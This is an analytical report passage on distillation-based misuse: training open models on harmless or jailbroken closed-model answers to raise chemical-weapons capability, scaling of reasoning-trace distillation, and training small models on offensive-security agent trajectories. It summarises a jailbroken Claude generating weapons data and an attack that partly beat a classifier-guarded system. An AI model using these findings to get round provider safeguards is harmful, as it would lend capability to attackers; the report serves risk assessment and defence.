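The evidence that training gave Llama new knowledge is thin. The researchers checked how often it named a correct sequence of reactions for producing a substance, using 40 answers for each of four tasks. On one task, the rate rose from zero to 11 percent. Kaunismaa and colleagues take this as a sign that harmless data can teach a model a harmful method it didn't know. But 11 percent of 40 is about four answers, so the rise could be chance, or Llama may already have known the method and rarely produced it. The rate barely changed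 on two other tasks. On the fourth, it fell from 23 percent to zero, which is much harder to attribute to chance, so this test gives stronger evidence that training made Llama forget something.

The results best fit the explanation that the student became better at using existing knowledge. It seems to have improved mainly at turning a known method into a detailed and coherent procedure. When the researchers put the correct sequence of reactions in the prompt, the trained student generally used it as well as or better than the untrained one, and did much better on two tasks. The production tasks, where knowing the right method matters most, also mostly had the smallest gains.

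Repairing earlier damage could account for only about a tenth of the improvement from training. Altering a model so that it never refuses might make it worse at chemistry, and any further training might restore what it lost. On the harmless tasks, the original Llama scored 0.87, the altered version scored 0.81, and the altered version scored 1.41 after training.

If harmless answers mainly improve the use of knowledge that the student already has, a student that never had the knowledge should gain less from them. That would be a reason to remove hazardous text from an open model's original training data, as Tse and colleagues favour, at least to defend against attackers who can collect only harmless answers. Nobody has shown this directly, since all four students were ordinary models with no such filtering reported. Kaunismaa and colleagues list related ideas for future work, including making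 open models unlearn hazardous facts or planting false information in them.

### How much protection the safeguards gave

A provider's safeguards at least force the attacker to use harmless data. To measure how much this limits the attacker, the researchers also trained Llama 3.3 70B on answers about chemical weapons from a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They excluded the agents that appeared in the test. The harmful data gave a PGR of 50.9 percent, compared with 33.7 percent for harmless data generated in the same way. On this measure, perfect safeguards would cut the attacker's gain by about a third.

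The measure could be wrong in either direction. A jailbreak can lower the quality of a model's answers, which would make the harmful data worse than what an attacker could get from an unguarded model. This is probably not a large problem, because Claude did slightly better on harmless tasks with the jailbreak than without it. Excluding the tested agents matters more. A fair test of generalisation required it, but an attacker who could get harmful answers would ask about the exact weapon of interest, and might not need to train a student model at all. The one-third figure therefore probably understates what safeguards achieve.

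Kaunismaa and colleagues also point out that harmless data from Claude 4 Opus (71.1 percent) beat harmful data from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (50.9 percent). They conclude that progress in closed models outweighs the effect of safeguards. The result is a fair warning that safety assessments go out of date when better teachers appear. But it doesn't show that safeguards on the newer model are unimportant, because the comparison doesn't include harmful data from Opus, which might have produced a larger gain.

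An adapted version of the attack also worked against Anthropic's classifier-guarded demonstration system, closing 49 percent of the gap. That system had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks.

### How far the result carries

The study shows that training an open model on harmless answers from a closed model can improve its written answers to dangerous chemistry questions, and that a stronger teacher improves them more. It doesn't measure uplift to a person. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a design that comes closer to measuring this, in which non-experts write a complete plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Even a good plan doesn't show that its writer has the practical skill to carry it out.

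All of the models are also old. The best open models are now only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the lag has shrunk since 2025. If the lag in chemistry is at all similar, today's best open models are well ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in 2024. Even in the study, DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, scored 3.9 on the harmless chemistry tasks, against 2.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.4 for the trained Llama. An attacker who could run R1, which is much larger than Llama, would have had little reason to train Llama on Claude's answers.

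The percentages probably don't describe what an attacker could gain today, because the study didn't test a modern open model with a modern teacher. A modern open model has less to learn from an old teacher, but modern teachers are also better.

Nobody appears to have published a replication in biology or cyber. Kaunismaa and colleagues name biology as an open question because it may depend more on knowledge, and their results give some reason to expect a difference. If harmless answers mostly help a student model use what it already knows, they should help less when the model lacks a fact it needs. The only direct evidence in biology is the single task about a biological agent. Harmless biology answers did help on that task, but the experts who validated the judge never saw it.

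Fine-tuning may also generalise poorly in biology. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) studied two small Qwen models and found that longer fine-tuning kept improving their performance on questions like those in the training data, but their performance on other kinds of questions peaked early and then fell. An attacker who trains a student on harmless answers needs it to do well on questions unlike those it was trained on. The experiment didn't involve dangerous tasks or a closed teacher, so it only raises doubt about whether the chemistry result would carry over to biology.

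## How many reasoning traces a small open model needs

The student models in the chemistry study learned from a few thousand finished answers. Student models usually learn more from a reasoning trace than from an answer alone, and since 2025 researchers have tested how many traces they need. Most of that work is in mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

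A student model trained only on a competition problem and its answer, say 809, has just a few tokens to learn from. It can lower its loss by memorising the number, which won't help with the next problem. A reasoning trace for the same problem may run to thousands of tokens, most of which follow from the preceding text in small steps, and many of those steps recur in other problems. Traces also show how to notice a mistake and backtrack. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves, for a simplified task, that a student trained on such traces avoids exponential growth in the computation it needs to reach an answer.

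In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) conclude from earlier work that training on traces transfers far more of a teacher's reasoning ability than training on final answers alone. An experiment from *OpenThoughts*, a project that builds public reasoning datasets, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a student model on 12,000 full traces and another on the same traces with the self-reflection cut out. The cuts shortened the average trace from about 11,600 tokens to 300, and the average score on four tests of mathematics, science and coding fell from 51.4 to 26.3.

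One of the four was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, each worth 3.3 percentage points. The student trained on the shortened traces scored 5.0 percent, worse than the 15.0 percent it scored with no training. Since the cut removed 97 percent of the text, the experiment can't separate the value of self-correction from that of length.

### A thousand traces or a million

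Two results from early 2025 suggested that very few traces are enough. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini, which Google's API still showed at the time. The model went from 8 correct AIME problems to 15, and it solved two more when the researchers made it keep reasoning each time it would have stopped. Gemini solved 18, so training alone gave a PGR of 70 percent. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) then reported a larger gain for the same student with only 817 worked solutions, selected from the output of several models and human experts.

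Other projects used roughly a thousand times as much data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) presented smaller models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from R1, its open-weight reasoning model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that these smaller models ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and trained on about 800,000 samples, of which about 600,000 involved reasoning. Guha and colleagues used up to 1.2 million traces.

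| Trained model | Student | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | Qwen2.5 32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5 32B | Several models and human experts | 817 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | about 27% | 72.6% |
| R1-Distill 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | – | 51.3% |
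| OpenThinker3 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | QwQ-32B | 1,200,000 | 15.0% | 69.0% |

The "before" figure for R1-Distill 32B is the s1 paper's score for a closely related model. The s1 and LIMO rows use the same student model but start ten points apart because s1 scored one answer per problem and LIMO averaged the scores of sixteen. LIMO's larger gain is therefore weak evidence that its data was better.

At 32 billion parameters, the model trained on 800,000 samples solved about seven more AIME problems than the one trained on 1,000. R1 is a stronger teacher than the Gemini model, which might explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Guha and colleagues report that a student trained on the same 1,000 questions scored 56.7 percent whether R1 or Gemini answered them.

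Ye and colleagues argue that a small, careful set beats a large one. Their student model averaged 81.3 percent on three mathematics tests after training on LIMO's 817 examples, and 70.4 percent after training on an earlier OpenThoughts dataset of 114,000. But Guha and colleagues report 83.7 percent on the same tests for their own 32-billion-parameter model trained on that larger dataset, so the lower score in the LIMO comparison may simply reflect a poor training run. On these numbers, the 817 examples came close to matching the 114,000 but didn't beat them.

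Building the small datasets also took more requests to the teacher than the number of traces in them. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 traces from Gemini and kept 1,000, and a provider watching for distillation would have seen all 59,000 requests.

### Reading a scaling curve

The OpenThoughts project published scores for one student, Qwen2.5 7B, at several dataset sizes. Gains from more data usually shrink as the dataset grows, so it is more informative to ask what each tenfold increase adds than what each extra trace adds. If the score rises from s₁ to s₂ when the number of traces rises from n₁ to n₂, then:

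Gain per tenfold increase = (s₂ − s₁) / log₁₀(n₂ / n₁)

Increasing the number of traces from 12,000 to 100,000 raised the AIME 2024 score from 34.0 to 54.3, a gain of 20.3 points. The dataset grew 8.3-fold, and log₁₀(8.3) is 0.92, so the gain per tenfold increase is 20.3 / 0.92, or 22.0 points. The table shows the same calculation for the next increase in dataset size and for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

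| Traces | AIME 2024 | Gain per tenfold increase | GPQA Diamond | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | – | 24.6% | – |
| 12,000 | 34.0% | – | 45.6% | – |
| 100,000 | 54.3% | 22.0 | 51.0% | 5.9 |
| 1,200,000 | 69.0% | 13.6 | 53.7% | 2.5 |

In mathematics, more traces kept raising the score, but each extra point took about 4,300 traces in the first step and about 75,000 in the second. If the second rate held, 12 million traces would bring the score to about 83 percent. The true figure would probably be lower, because the gain per trace is already shrinking.

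The science curve flattens much earlier. The first 12,000 traces produced 72 percent of the total gain on GPQA, compared with 35 percent on AIME. Some of that early gain may have come from learning to give answers in the right form rather than from learning science, because the untrained model did no better than guessing on the four-option questions. Only 100,000 of the 1.2 million traces were about science, so the curve might have kept rising with a different mixture.

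The slopes are rough estimates because they come from separate experiments, AIME has only 30 problems, and Guha and colleagues saw dips and jumps in their curves that retraining and retesting didn't fully explain.

### Why both kinds of result can be right

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the student already gains the ability to reason during pre-training on trillions of tokens, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". If so, a student needs far fewer traces to bring out a skill it nearly has than to learn one it lacks. The chemistry results fit this, since harmless answers seemed mainly to help students use what they already knew.

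The LIMO experiments are the best direct test of how much pre-training matters. Ye and colleagues trained an older and a newer Qwen model of the same size on the same 817 examples. The older model, which had weaker pre-training in mathematics and code, scored 10.0 percent on AIME 2024, against 57.1 percent for the newer one. The older model was presumably worse before this training as well, so the scores show where the two ended up rather than how much each learned. Still, even 100,000 traces didn't fully make up for a weak start in the OpenThoughts experiments, where Llama 3.1 8B rose from 4.7 to 37.0 percent and Qwen2.5 7B rose from 15.0 to 54.3 percent.

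Research from 2026 found that part of what a student model learns is to finish its answers. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, held the number of training updates fixed and varied the number of different traces. A 7-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on 400 traces beat one trained once on 51,200 traces by 12 to 26 points, depending on the test. Models trained on a single pass finished 24 percent of their answers, while those trained on repeated data finished up to 89 percent, and unfinished answers score nothing. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found the same pattern with a larger student, where repeating 2,500 examples worked better than one pass over 20,000.

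So some experiments that seemed to show that a model needed more data may have shown that it needed more training on the data it had. More data still helped once training was long enough. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, Kopiczko and colleagues used four times as many traces, repeated each the same number of times as before, and raised the share of problems the student solved at least once from 55.0 to 66.6 percent. With a much weaker teacher, more data and training lowered the best result.

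Larger training sets seem to add breadth. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and twelve other kinds of reasoning. With about 15,000 traces, one per problem, a student matched a model trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, but not in the other kinds of reasoning. With 39,000 correct traces, it almost matched that model in those too, and adding 98,000 traces that ended in wrong answers closed the remaining gap. Hou and colleagues also had a model label the solution methods in the traces, which produced a list of 138 methods, many of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare ones.

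On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with about ten options per question, one student model scored 1.1 percent, far below the roughly 10 percent expected from guessing. Its answers were probably in a format the scoring program couldn't read, so some of the apparent gain in general reasoning may only reflect better formatting.

The early 2025 results are a poor guide to what 1,000 traces would do for an attacker today. The s1 and LIMO students were ordinary chat models that had not yet learned to reason at length, and much of their gain came from learning to do so. Current open-weight models often have this ability already. As in chemistry, the full R1 already scored higher than the distilled students, with 79.8 percent on AIME 2024.

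### Which traces teach best

A student model learns more from hard problems than from easy ones. When Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 traces at random from their pool, the student scored 36.7 percent on AIME 2024. Choosing for difficulty, variety and quality together raised the score to 50.0 percent. Using all 59,000 traces gave 53.3 percent, but the difference between those last two scores is too small to distinguish from chance. Ye and colleagues found that training on 500 hard problems gave a score 16 points higher than training on 500 easy ones, though their hard problems came from past AIME papers and so also resembled the test. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) used a newer selection method and, with 5,000 mathematics examples, matched a model trained on 89,000. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the structure and quality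 of traces matter more than their number.

Whether a trace ends in a correct answer matters little. Only 54 percent of the s1 traces did. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, and none clearly beat keeping all the traces. In a separate comparison, checking answers helped a 32-billion-parameter student slightly and hurt a 7-billion-parameter one. Kopiczko and colleagues trained students only on traces with wrong answers and saw no harm. They suggest that teachers fail mostly on hard problems, and that a student can learn from a serious attempt even if it fails.

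Muennighoff and colleagues needed questions that were difficult and covered varied topics. Guha and colleagues got better results from the best two sources of coding questions than from sixteen, but possibly only because the sixteen included worse sources. They also had the teacher answer each question sixteen times, so their 1.2 million traces cover at most about 75,000 questions. Different solutions to the same question seem to supply much of the variety a student needs, which fits Hou and colleagues' finding about rare methods.

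The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. In the OpenThoughts experiments, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, despite being weaker on several of the tests. A student trained on Claude 3.7's answers to the s1 questions scored 40.0 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7 percent for students trained on answers from either Gemini or R1. Hou and colleagues found that traces from a tuned copy of the student improved general reasoning more than traces from a larger model, and that a mixture of the two worked best. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) proposes choosing traces that are informative but still close to how the student already writes. In chemistry, each better teacher within the Anthropic and OpenAI families produced a better student, but these results suggest that the trend may not hold between families or for long traces.

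### Students too small to learn from a strong teacher

Very small models can do worse with a strong teacher than with a weak one. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of each of ten student models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One version learned from long traces full of reflection, the other from short, direct solutions. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

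| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Long traces began to help somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and in about the same range for the Llama students. Teacher size mattered less. A large teacher was worse than a small one only for students of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and only by a few points.

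Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack the background knowledge to follow a strong teacher. In support of this, a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had less trouble than a general model of the same size. But their students went through the data only twice, and given what Kopiczko and colleagues found about repetition, some of the small students may have needed longer training rather than easier traces. Mixing long and short solutions also helped, raising the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone.

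This limit offers little protection against misuse, because 7-billion-parameter student models gained a great deal from long traces in several of these studies, and a model of that size runs on a good home computer.

### How far mathematics predicts biology and cyber

Reasoning learned from mathematics carries over to some science questions. Training on LIMO's examples, which were all mathematical, raised the student's score on GPQA Diamond from 48.0 to 66.7 percent. But GPQA mixes biology with physics and chemistry, and many physics questions are close to applied mathematics, so the overall score is weak evidence of ability in biology.

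*From Weeks to Hours* used M23k, a public set of about 23,000 medical questions with reasoning traces. A student model trained on 1,000 selected examples came within 0.6 percent of one trained on the full set. This resembles the mathematics results, but medical exam questions have known answers and draw on textbook facts that appear many times in any large model's pre-training data, so 1,000 traces may not be enough for specialised laboratory work.

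Missing facts are the clearest reason to expect a difference. A student can sometimes derive a formula it has forgotten, but it can't reason its way to the result of an experiment it has never read about. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and found that longer thinking did not yet work well on tasks that depend on knowledge. In the OpenThoughts experiments, the score on a set of expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, fell from 12.7 to 10.2 percent after 1.2 million traces. Those questions were too hard for every small model tested, so the test could have missed a modest gain. Traces can contain facts as well as methods, but a student learns only the facts in its traces, and 1,000 traces can't contain many.

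Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, such as recognising when a culture looks wrong, which people mostly learn by practice. Much of it is never written down, so a teacher model trained on text may not have it to pass on.

The lack of automatic checking in biology may not be another obstacle, because students in the mathematics results learned well even from wrong answers. But a failed proof attempt still contains plenty of valid steps, and the student is mainly learning how to search and check. If a biology trace contains a false fact, the student may learn it. Checking probably matters more the more a student relies on its traces for knowledge rather than method. It also matters for evaluating the training, because someone who can't judge the answers can't tell whether the student has improved or only become more fluent.

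Cyber is closer to mathematics in this respect. Ordinary programming tests are a rough guide to cyber capability, and their results suggest that 1,000 traces would improve a small student only a little. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the OpenThoughts student rose only from 36.2 to 43.7 percent with 100,000 traces, then to 64.5 percent with 1.2 million. Llama 3.1 8B gained much more from the same 100,000, rising from about 13 to 44 percent, so the number of traces a student needs depends heavily on its starting ability.

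Real intrusions are also much longer than programming problems, and some mistakes in them can't be undone, whereas a student model working on an AIME problem can reconsider any earlier step before it commits to an answer. If a model writes a trace without running any commands, the trace contains no real results and can't teach a student how to respond to them.

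## Training open models on records of agents doing security tasks

Agent trajectories record each command along with the computer's response, so they include the real results that a reasoning trace lacks. The student is usually trained to predict only the agent's text, given the earlier results, so it learns what to do next based on what just happened. A single answer may contain the right command, but it leaves out how the agent decided where to look and what it did when its first attempts failed.

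*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that student models learn more when the trajectories show the teacher searching for a solution and recovering from mistakes. The task was to gain full control of a Linux computer, starting from an ordinary user's account. The researchers collected one set of trajectories from a teacher that had seen the solution and another from the same teacher when it had to find the solution itself. The first set was shorter and cleaner, but students trained on it solved 65.2 percent of new practice tasks, compared with 73.2 percent for students trained on the second. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the second set and kept the commands and results, students trained on it solved 56.4 percent.

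### Why security suits this kind of training

Much of this research uses capture-the-flag challenges, practice contests in which an agent proves success by finding a hidden string (the flag). A program can check the string, so researchers can have a teacher model attempt hundreds of challenges and keep only the successes, without an expert reading any of the attempts. Scoring was less reliable in the chemistry study, where even the better of the two methods missed about half of the planted mistakes.

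Checks on real software are less reliable. The usual method is to run the agent's input on a vulnerable version of a program and on the repaired version, and to accept the input if it crashes only the vulnerable one. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, explains that a correct input fails this check if the repair was incomplete, because it crashes both versions, and that unrelated changes between the versions can also reverse the result. These errors lead training to penalise correct inputs or reward incorrect ones.

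### Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo

Organisers of security contests usually shut down their servers afterwards, which leaves few places to record agents at work. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated the contests instead. One copy of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, played the contestant. Another copy played the computer, guided by a solution that a human contestant had published, and gave small hints when the first got stuck. This produced 9,464 trajectories for training.

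Later in 2025, much the same team used working challenges instead. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 658 challenges from a university's teaching archive and had the open models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder attempt them. The models solved 274. The researchers removed duplicates and kept at most two successful attempts per challenge, which left 486 trajectories.

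Both studies trained Qwen3 models and tested them on the same 323 challenges from three benchmarks. InterCode-CTF has high-school-level challenges, NYU CTF Bench has university-level ones, and Cybench has challenges from professional contests. The table gives the share of challenges solved.

| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B before training | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
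| After 486 CTF-Dojo trajectories | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
| After 9,464 Cyber-Zero trajectories | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (teacher in both) | 82.5% | 6.2% | 27.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.8% | 18.2% | 30.0% | 39.0% |

The PGR relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 75 percent for Cyber-Zero and 65 percent for CTF-Dojo, but much of the improvement came on easy challenges. On Cybench, the student went from solving two of the 40 challenges to solving seven, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved ten. Small differences in this table mean little, since the Cyber-Zero paper reports 43.3 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same three benchmarks.

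The students' training data also depended partly on human work. In both studies, the teachers had help from published human solutions, which in CTF-Dojo raised the share of training challenges that Qwen3-Coder could solve from 23.9 to 32.5 percent. The researchers removed the solutions from the trajectories before training, but the teachers would not have produced some of the successful trajectories without them.

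CTF-Dojo came close to Cyber-Zero's result with 486 trajectories, a twentieth as many. To produce them, two teacher models made about 7,900 attempts, twelve per challenge between them, and each attempt took several turns. If the teachers had been closed models, their providers would have received tens of thousands of requests.

### The studies of 2026

Newer studies have mostly moved from contests to real software. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) trained models to repair security flaws and tested them on SEC-bench, a set of flaws from real projects. *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used CyberGym, in which an agent gets a description of a known flaw and the program's source code and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) also used CyberGym and had by far the largest training set.

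| Study | Teacher | Student | Trajectories | Test | Before | After | Closed model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normann and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash (open) | Qwen3 4B | 2,000 | Taking control of a Linux computer | 40.8% | 79.2% | 100% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Lbath and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | Gemma 4 31B | 1,194 | SEC-bench | 58.0% | 72.7% | 74.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) |
| Yang and colleagues | GLM 5.2 (open) | Qwen 3.5 397B | – | CyberGym | 29.6% | 58.1% | – |
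| Li and colleagues (Feyospace) | Several | Qwen3.6 35B | 164,269 | CyberGym | 9.8% | 51.3% | 83.1% (Claude Mythos Preview) |

The two CyberGym rows aren't directly comparable because the time limits and the software running the models differed. Yang and colleagues' trained model, for example, scored 58.1 percent when this software periodically condensed its notes and 52.1 percent when it kept the full history.

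In the Feyospace result, the gain from training depended heavily on the starting model. The same training that added 42 points to the student in the table added only 9 to a newer Qwen model, which already scored 54.5 percent. Two larger open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored above 80 percent in the same tests, so an attacker with the hardware to run them would do better to download one than to train a smaller model.

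Training on a small number of trajectories can lower a model's score. When Lbath and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 220 trajectories, its score fell from 8.7 to 3.6 percent. With 880, the score rose to 16.0 percent and showed no sign of levelling off. In CTF-Dojo, the 14-billion-parameter student scored about the same after training on 100 trajectories as it had before. These training sets are similar in size to the sets of roughly a thousand examples that produced gains in chemistry and mathematics, but each trajectory takes far more requests to collect.

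### How much a closed teacher adds

Most of these gains came from open-weight teachers, which weakens the case that an attacker needs a closed model. In the Linux experiment, the open teacher solved 99.2 percent of the test runs itself, so a closed teacher could hardly have done better. Training mainly moved the skill from this teacher, whose weights take up about 160 gigabytes, to an 8-gigabyte student small enough for a machine that a person might own.

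Lbath and colleagues made the clearest comparison. They trained each student model once on trajectories from GPT-5.4-mini, a closed model, and once on trajectories from Gemma 4 31B. The largest student was Gemma 4 31B itself, so in the second case it learned from its own successful trajectories.

| Student | Before | Open teacher | Closed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
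| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B (smallest) | 6.0% | 10.7% | 9.3% |

The largest student scored 8 points higher with the closed teacher, solving 12 more of the 150 test tasks. For the two smaller students the difference was one or two tasks, too few to mean anything. The closed teacher also supplied about a third more trajectories, which could explain part of its advantage. On a second test, in programming languages that weren't in the training data, the closed teacher's students scored 2.4 to 6.7 points higher at every size. So a better teacher probably helps, but a student can get a fair part of the gain without one.

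CTF-Dojo avoided models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because they restrict distillation, so its use of open teachers isn't evidence that closed ones are no better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 36.2 percent of the CTF-Dojo training challenges without hints, compared with 30.4 percent for DeepSeek-V3, so it would probably have produced more trajectories, including some on harder challenges. A closed teacher should matter most for attacks that no open model can carry out, but none of these studies measures its effect on those attacks separately.

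### Better at security or better at using the tools

An agent can fail a security test because it doesn't understand the flaw, or because it writes commands in a format that the surrounding program can't read. Training on trajectories fixes both problems, but only fixing the first improves the agent's hacking ability.

Cyber-Zero tested a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained for software engineering. The model scored zero on all three benchmarks, but after training on the security trajectories it solved 46.2 percent of InterCode-CTF. Zhuo and colleagues examined its earlier failures and found that it had stopped following basic instructions. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size improved from 34.1 to 47.3 percent on that benchmark after the same training. Most of the first model's 46-point gain therefore probably came from recovering an ability that the software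 engineering training had damaged.

For CyberForge, we can separate the two effects with some arithmetic. Let c be the share of tasks on which the agent tests its repair after writing it, s₁ its success rate on those tasks and s₀ its success rate on the rest. Then:

Score = c × s₁ + (1 − c) × s₀

Before training, the 31-billion-parameter student tested its repair on 92.7 percent of tasks and succeeded on 62.6 percent of those. These successes amount to 58.0 percent of all tasks, which equals its overall score, so it must have failed nearly all the tasks where it didn't test its repair. After training by the closed teacher, it tested every repair and succeeded on 72.7 percent of tasks. If it had only learned to test every repair, with the same success rate as before, it would have scored 62.6 percent. By this estimate, more consistent testing accounts for 4.6 points of the gain and better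 repairs for the other 10.1.

The 12-billion-parameter student, by contrast, went from testing its repair on 20.7 percent of tasks to 82.7 percent, but its success rate on those tasks hardly changed. It had learned to complete the work and check it. This would still help an attacker, since an agent that never checks its work is of little use, but better instructions could provide some of the same benefit. The untrained model in the Linux experiment solved 42.1 percent of runs with detailed instructions and 21.7 percent with minimal ones.

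### From practice challenges to real intrusions

Contest scores can be too high because models have already seen the answers. NYU CTF Bench uses challenges from 2017 to 2023, and contestants have published solutions to many of them. *CTFusion* (2026) tested agents on that benchmark and in live contests, and most scored more than twice as high on the benchmark. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites CTFusion's figures of 14.4 percent on the benchmark and 6.3 percent in live contests. It also reports that one agent's score rose from 12.6 to 24.1 percent when it could search the web, partly because it submitted flags from public solutions. The live contests seem to have been about as difficult as the benchmark, but *CTFusion* cautions that nobody can cleanly separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of memory.

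Both 2025 studies kept their test challenges out of the training data. Qwen could have memorised solutions earlier, but that would explain a high score better than a gain, because it would have raised the score before training as well as after. Training may still have made Qwen better at using solutions it half remembered. Normann and colleagues took more care to keep test material out of training. They generated their own training tasks and excluded the programs, passwords and file locations that appear in the test.

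A bigger problem is that a contest challenge differs from an attack on a defended network. The contestant knows that a weakness exists and that the flag will confirm success, and faces no defenders. An intruder has to search many machines that may have no usable weakness, and a clumsy command can alert the defenders. Lbath and colleagues say that skill at contest tasks transfers poorly even to undefended real software.

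Agents also struggle with complications that are common in real networks. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), an autonomous agent nearly matched the best human teams, but agents often failed when a task required waiting for a service to change state or working through a website in several steps.

The tests on real software each cover only one stage of an attack. In CyberGym, the model must produce an input that triggers a known flaw, which is much easier than taking control of the machine. None of the three main Feyospace student models reached the top two of five levels on a benchmark for turning flaws into working attacks. The Linux task starts after the attacker has got into the machine.

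That experiment also shows that the learned skill can be narrow. Normann and colleagues left one family of weaknesses out of the training tasks. Their final model solved every run on the eleven other test scenarios but only two of ten on the scenario that tested the omitted family. The larger Gemma 4 31B, with no special training, solved all ten. The small student seems to have lacked background knowledge that the trajectories didn't supply. An attacker can't count on a real network having only the kinds of weaknesses the model was trained on.

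An agent that fails most of the time may still be useful to an attacker, who can try many targets and needs only one to be weak. The practice scores are decent evidence that training improves particular skills, but they are a poor guide to how often a student model could break into a defended organisation.

### Reinforcement learning in the same environments

Environments that check success automatically also suit reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher and lets the student practise recovering from its own mistakes. Normann and colleagues added it after supervised training on trajectories, and it raised the 4-billion-parameter student's score from 79.2 to 93.3 percent. Most of the gain came on tasks where the student was taking the right approach but ran out of turns. With a limit of five turns, the final model beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 78.3 to 66.7 percent. The researchers put the cost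 of training at about $121. Reinforcement learning helped little with the family of weaknesses missing from the training tasks, where success rose only from zero to two runs in ten.

It also brought a new kind of error. When the researchers added a reward for finishing in few turns, student models began trying familiar attacks before looking for evidence that they would work. Success on new tasks peaked at 90 percent, then fell to 75 percent as training continued, although success on the training tasks stayed high. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) similarly concludes that gains from reinforcement learning depend more on the design of the reward than on the size of the model.

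We can't tell from these results which method is better alone, because the reinforcement learning started from a student that had already been trained on trajectories. That order makes sense because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds, and a weak model may never succeed at a hard task. Training on a teacher's trajectories first can help it succeed occasionally.

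Protecting a closed model's outputs has a limited effect on this kind of training, because an attacker might need the model only for a first set of demonstrations, or not at all if an open model can supply them. *MiMo-V2.6* describes reinforcement learning on real software flaws, using a public collection with tens of thousands of confirmed cases. Reliable practice environments and the computing power to run many attempts are harder to obtain.

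### The defensive case

The people who publish this research mostly want to help defenders, and they have a good case. Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it, and an input that triggers the flaw can be used to test the repair. Normann and colleagues cite figures from Mozilla, which fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in Firefox in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, most of them found by AI agents. Small local models also let an organisation examine its systems without sending sensitive details to another company. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) applies distillation to small agents that defend a network.

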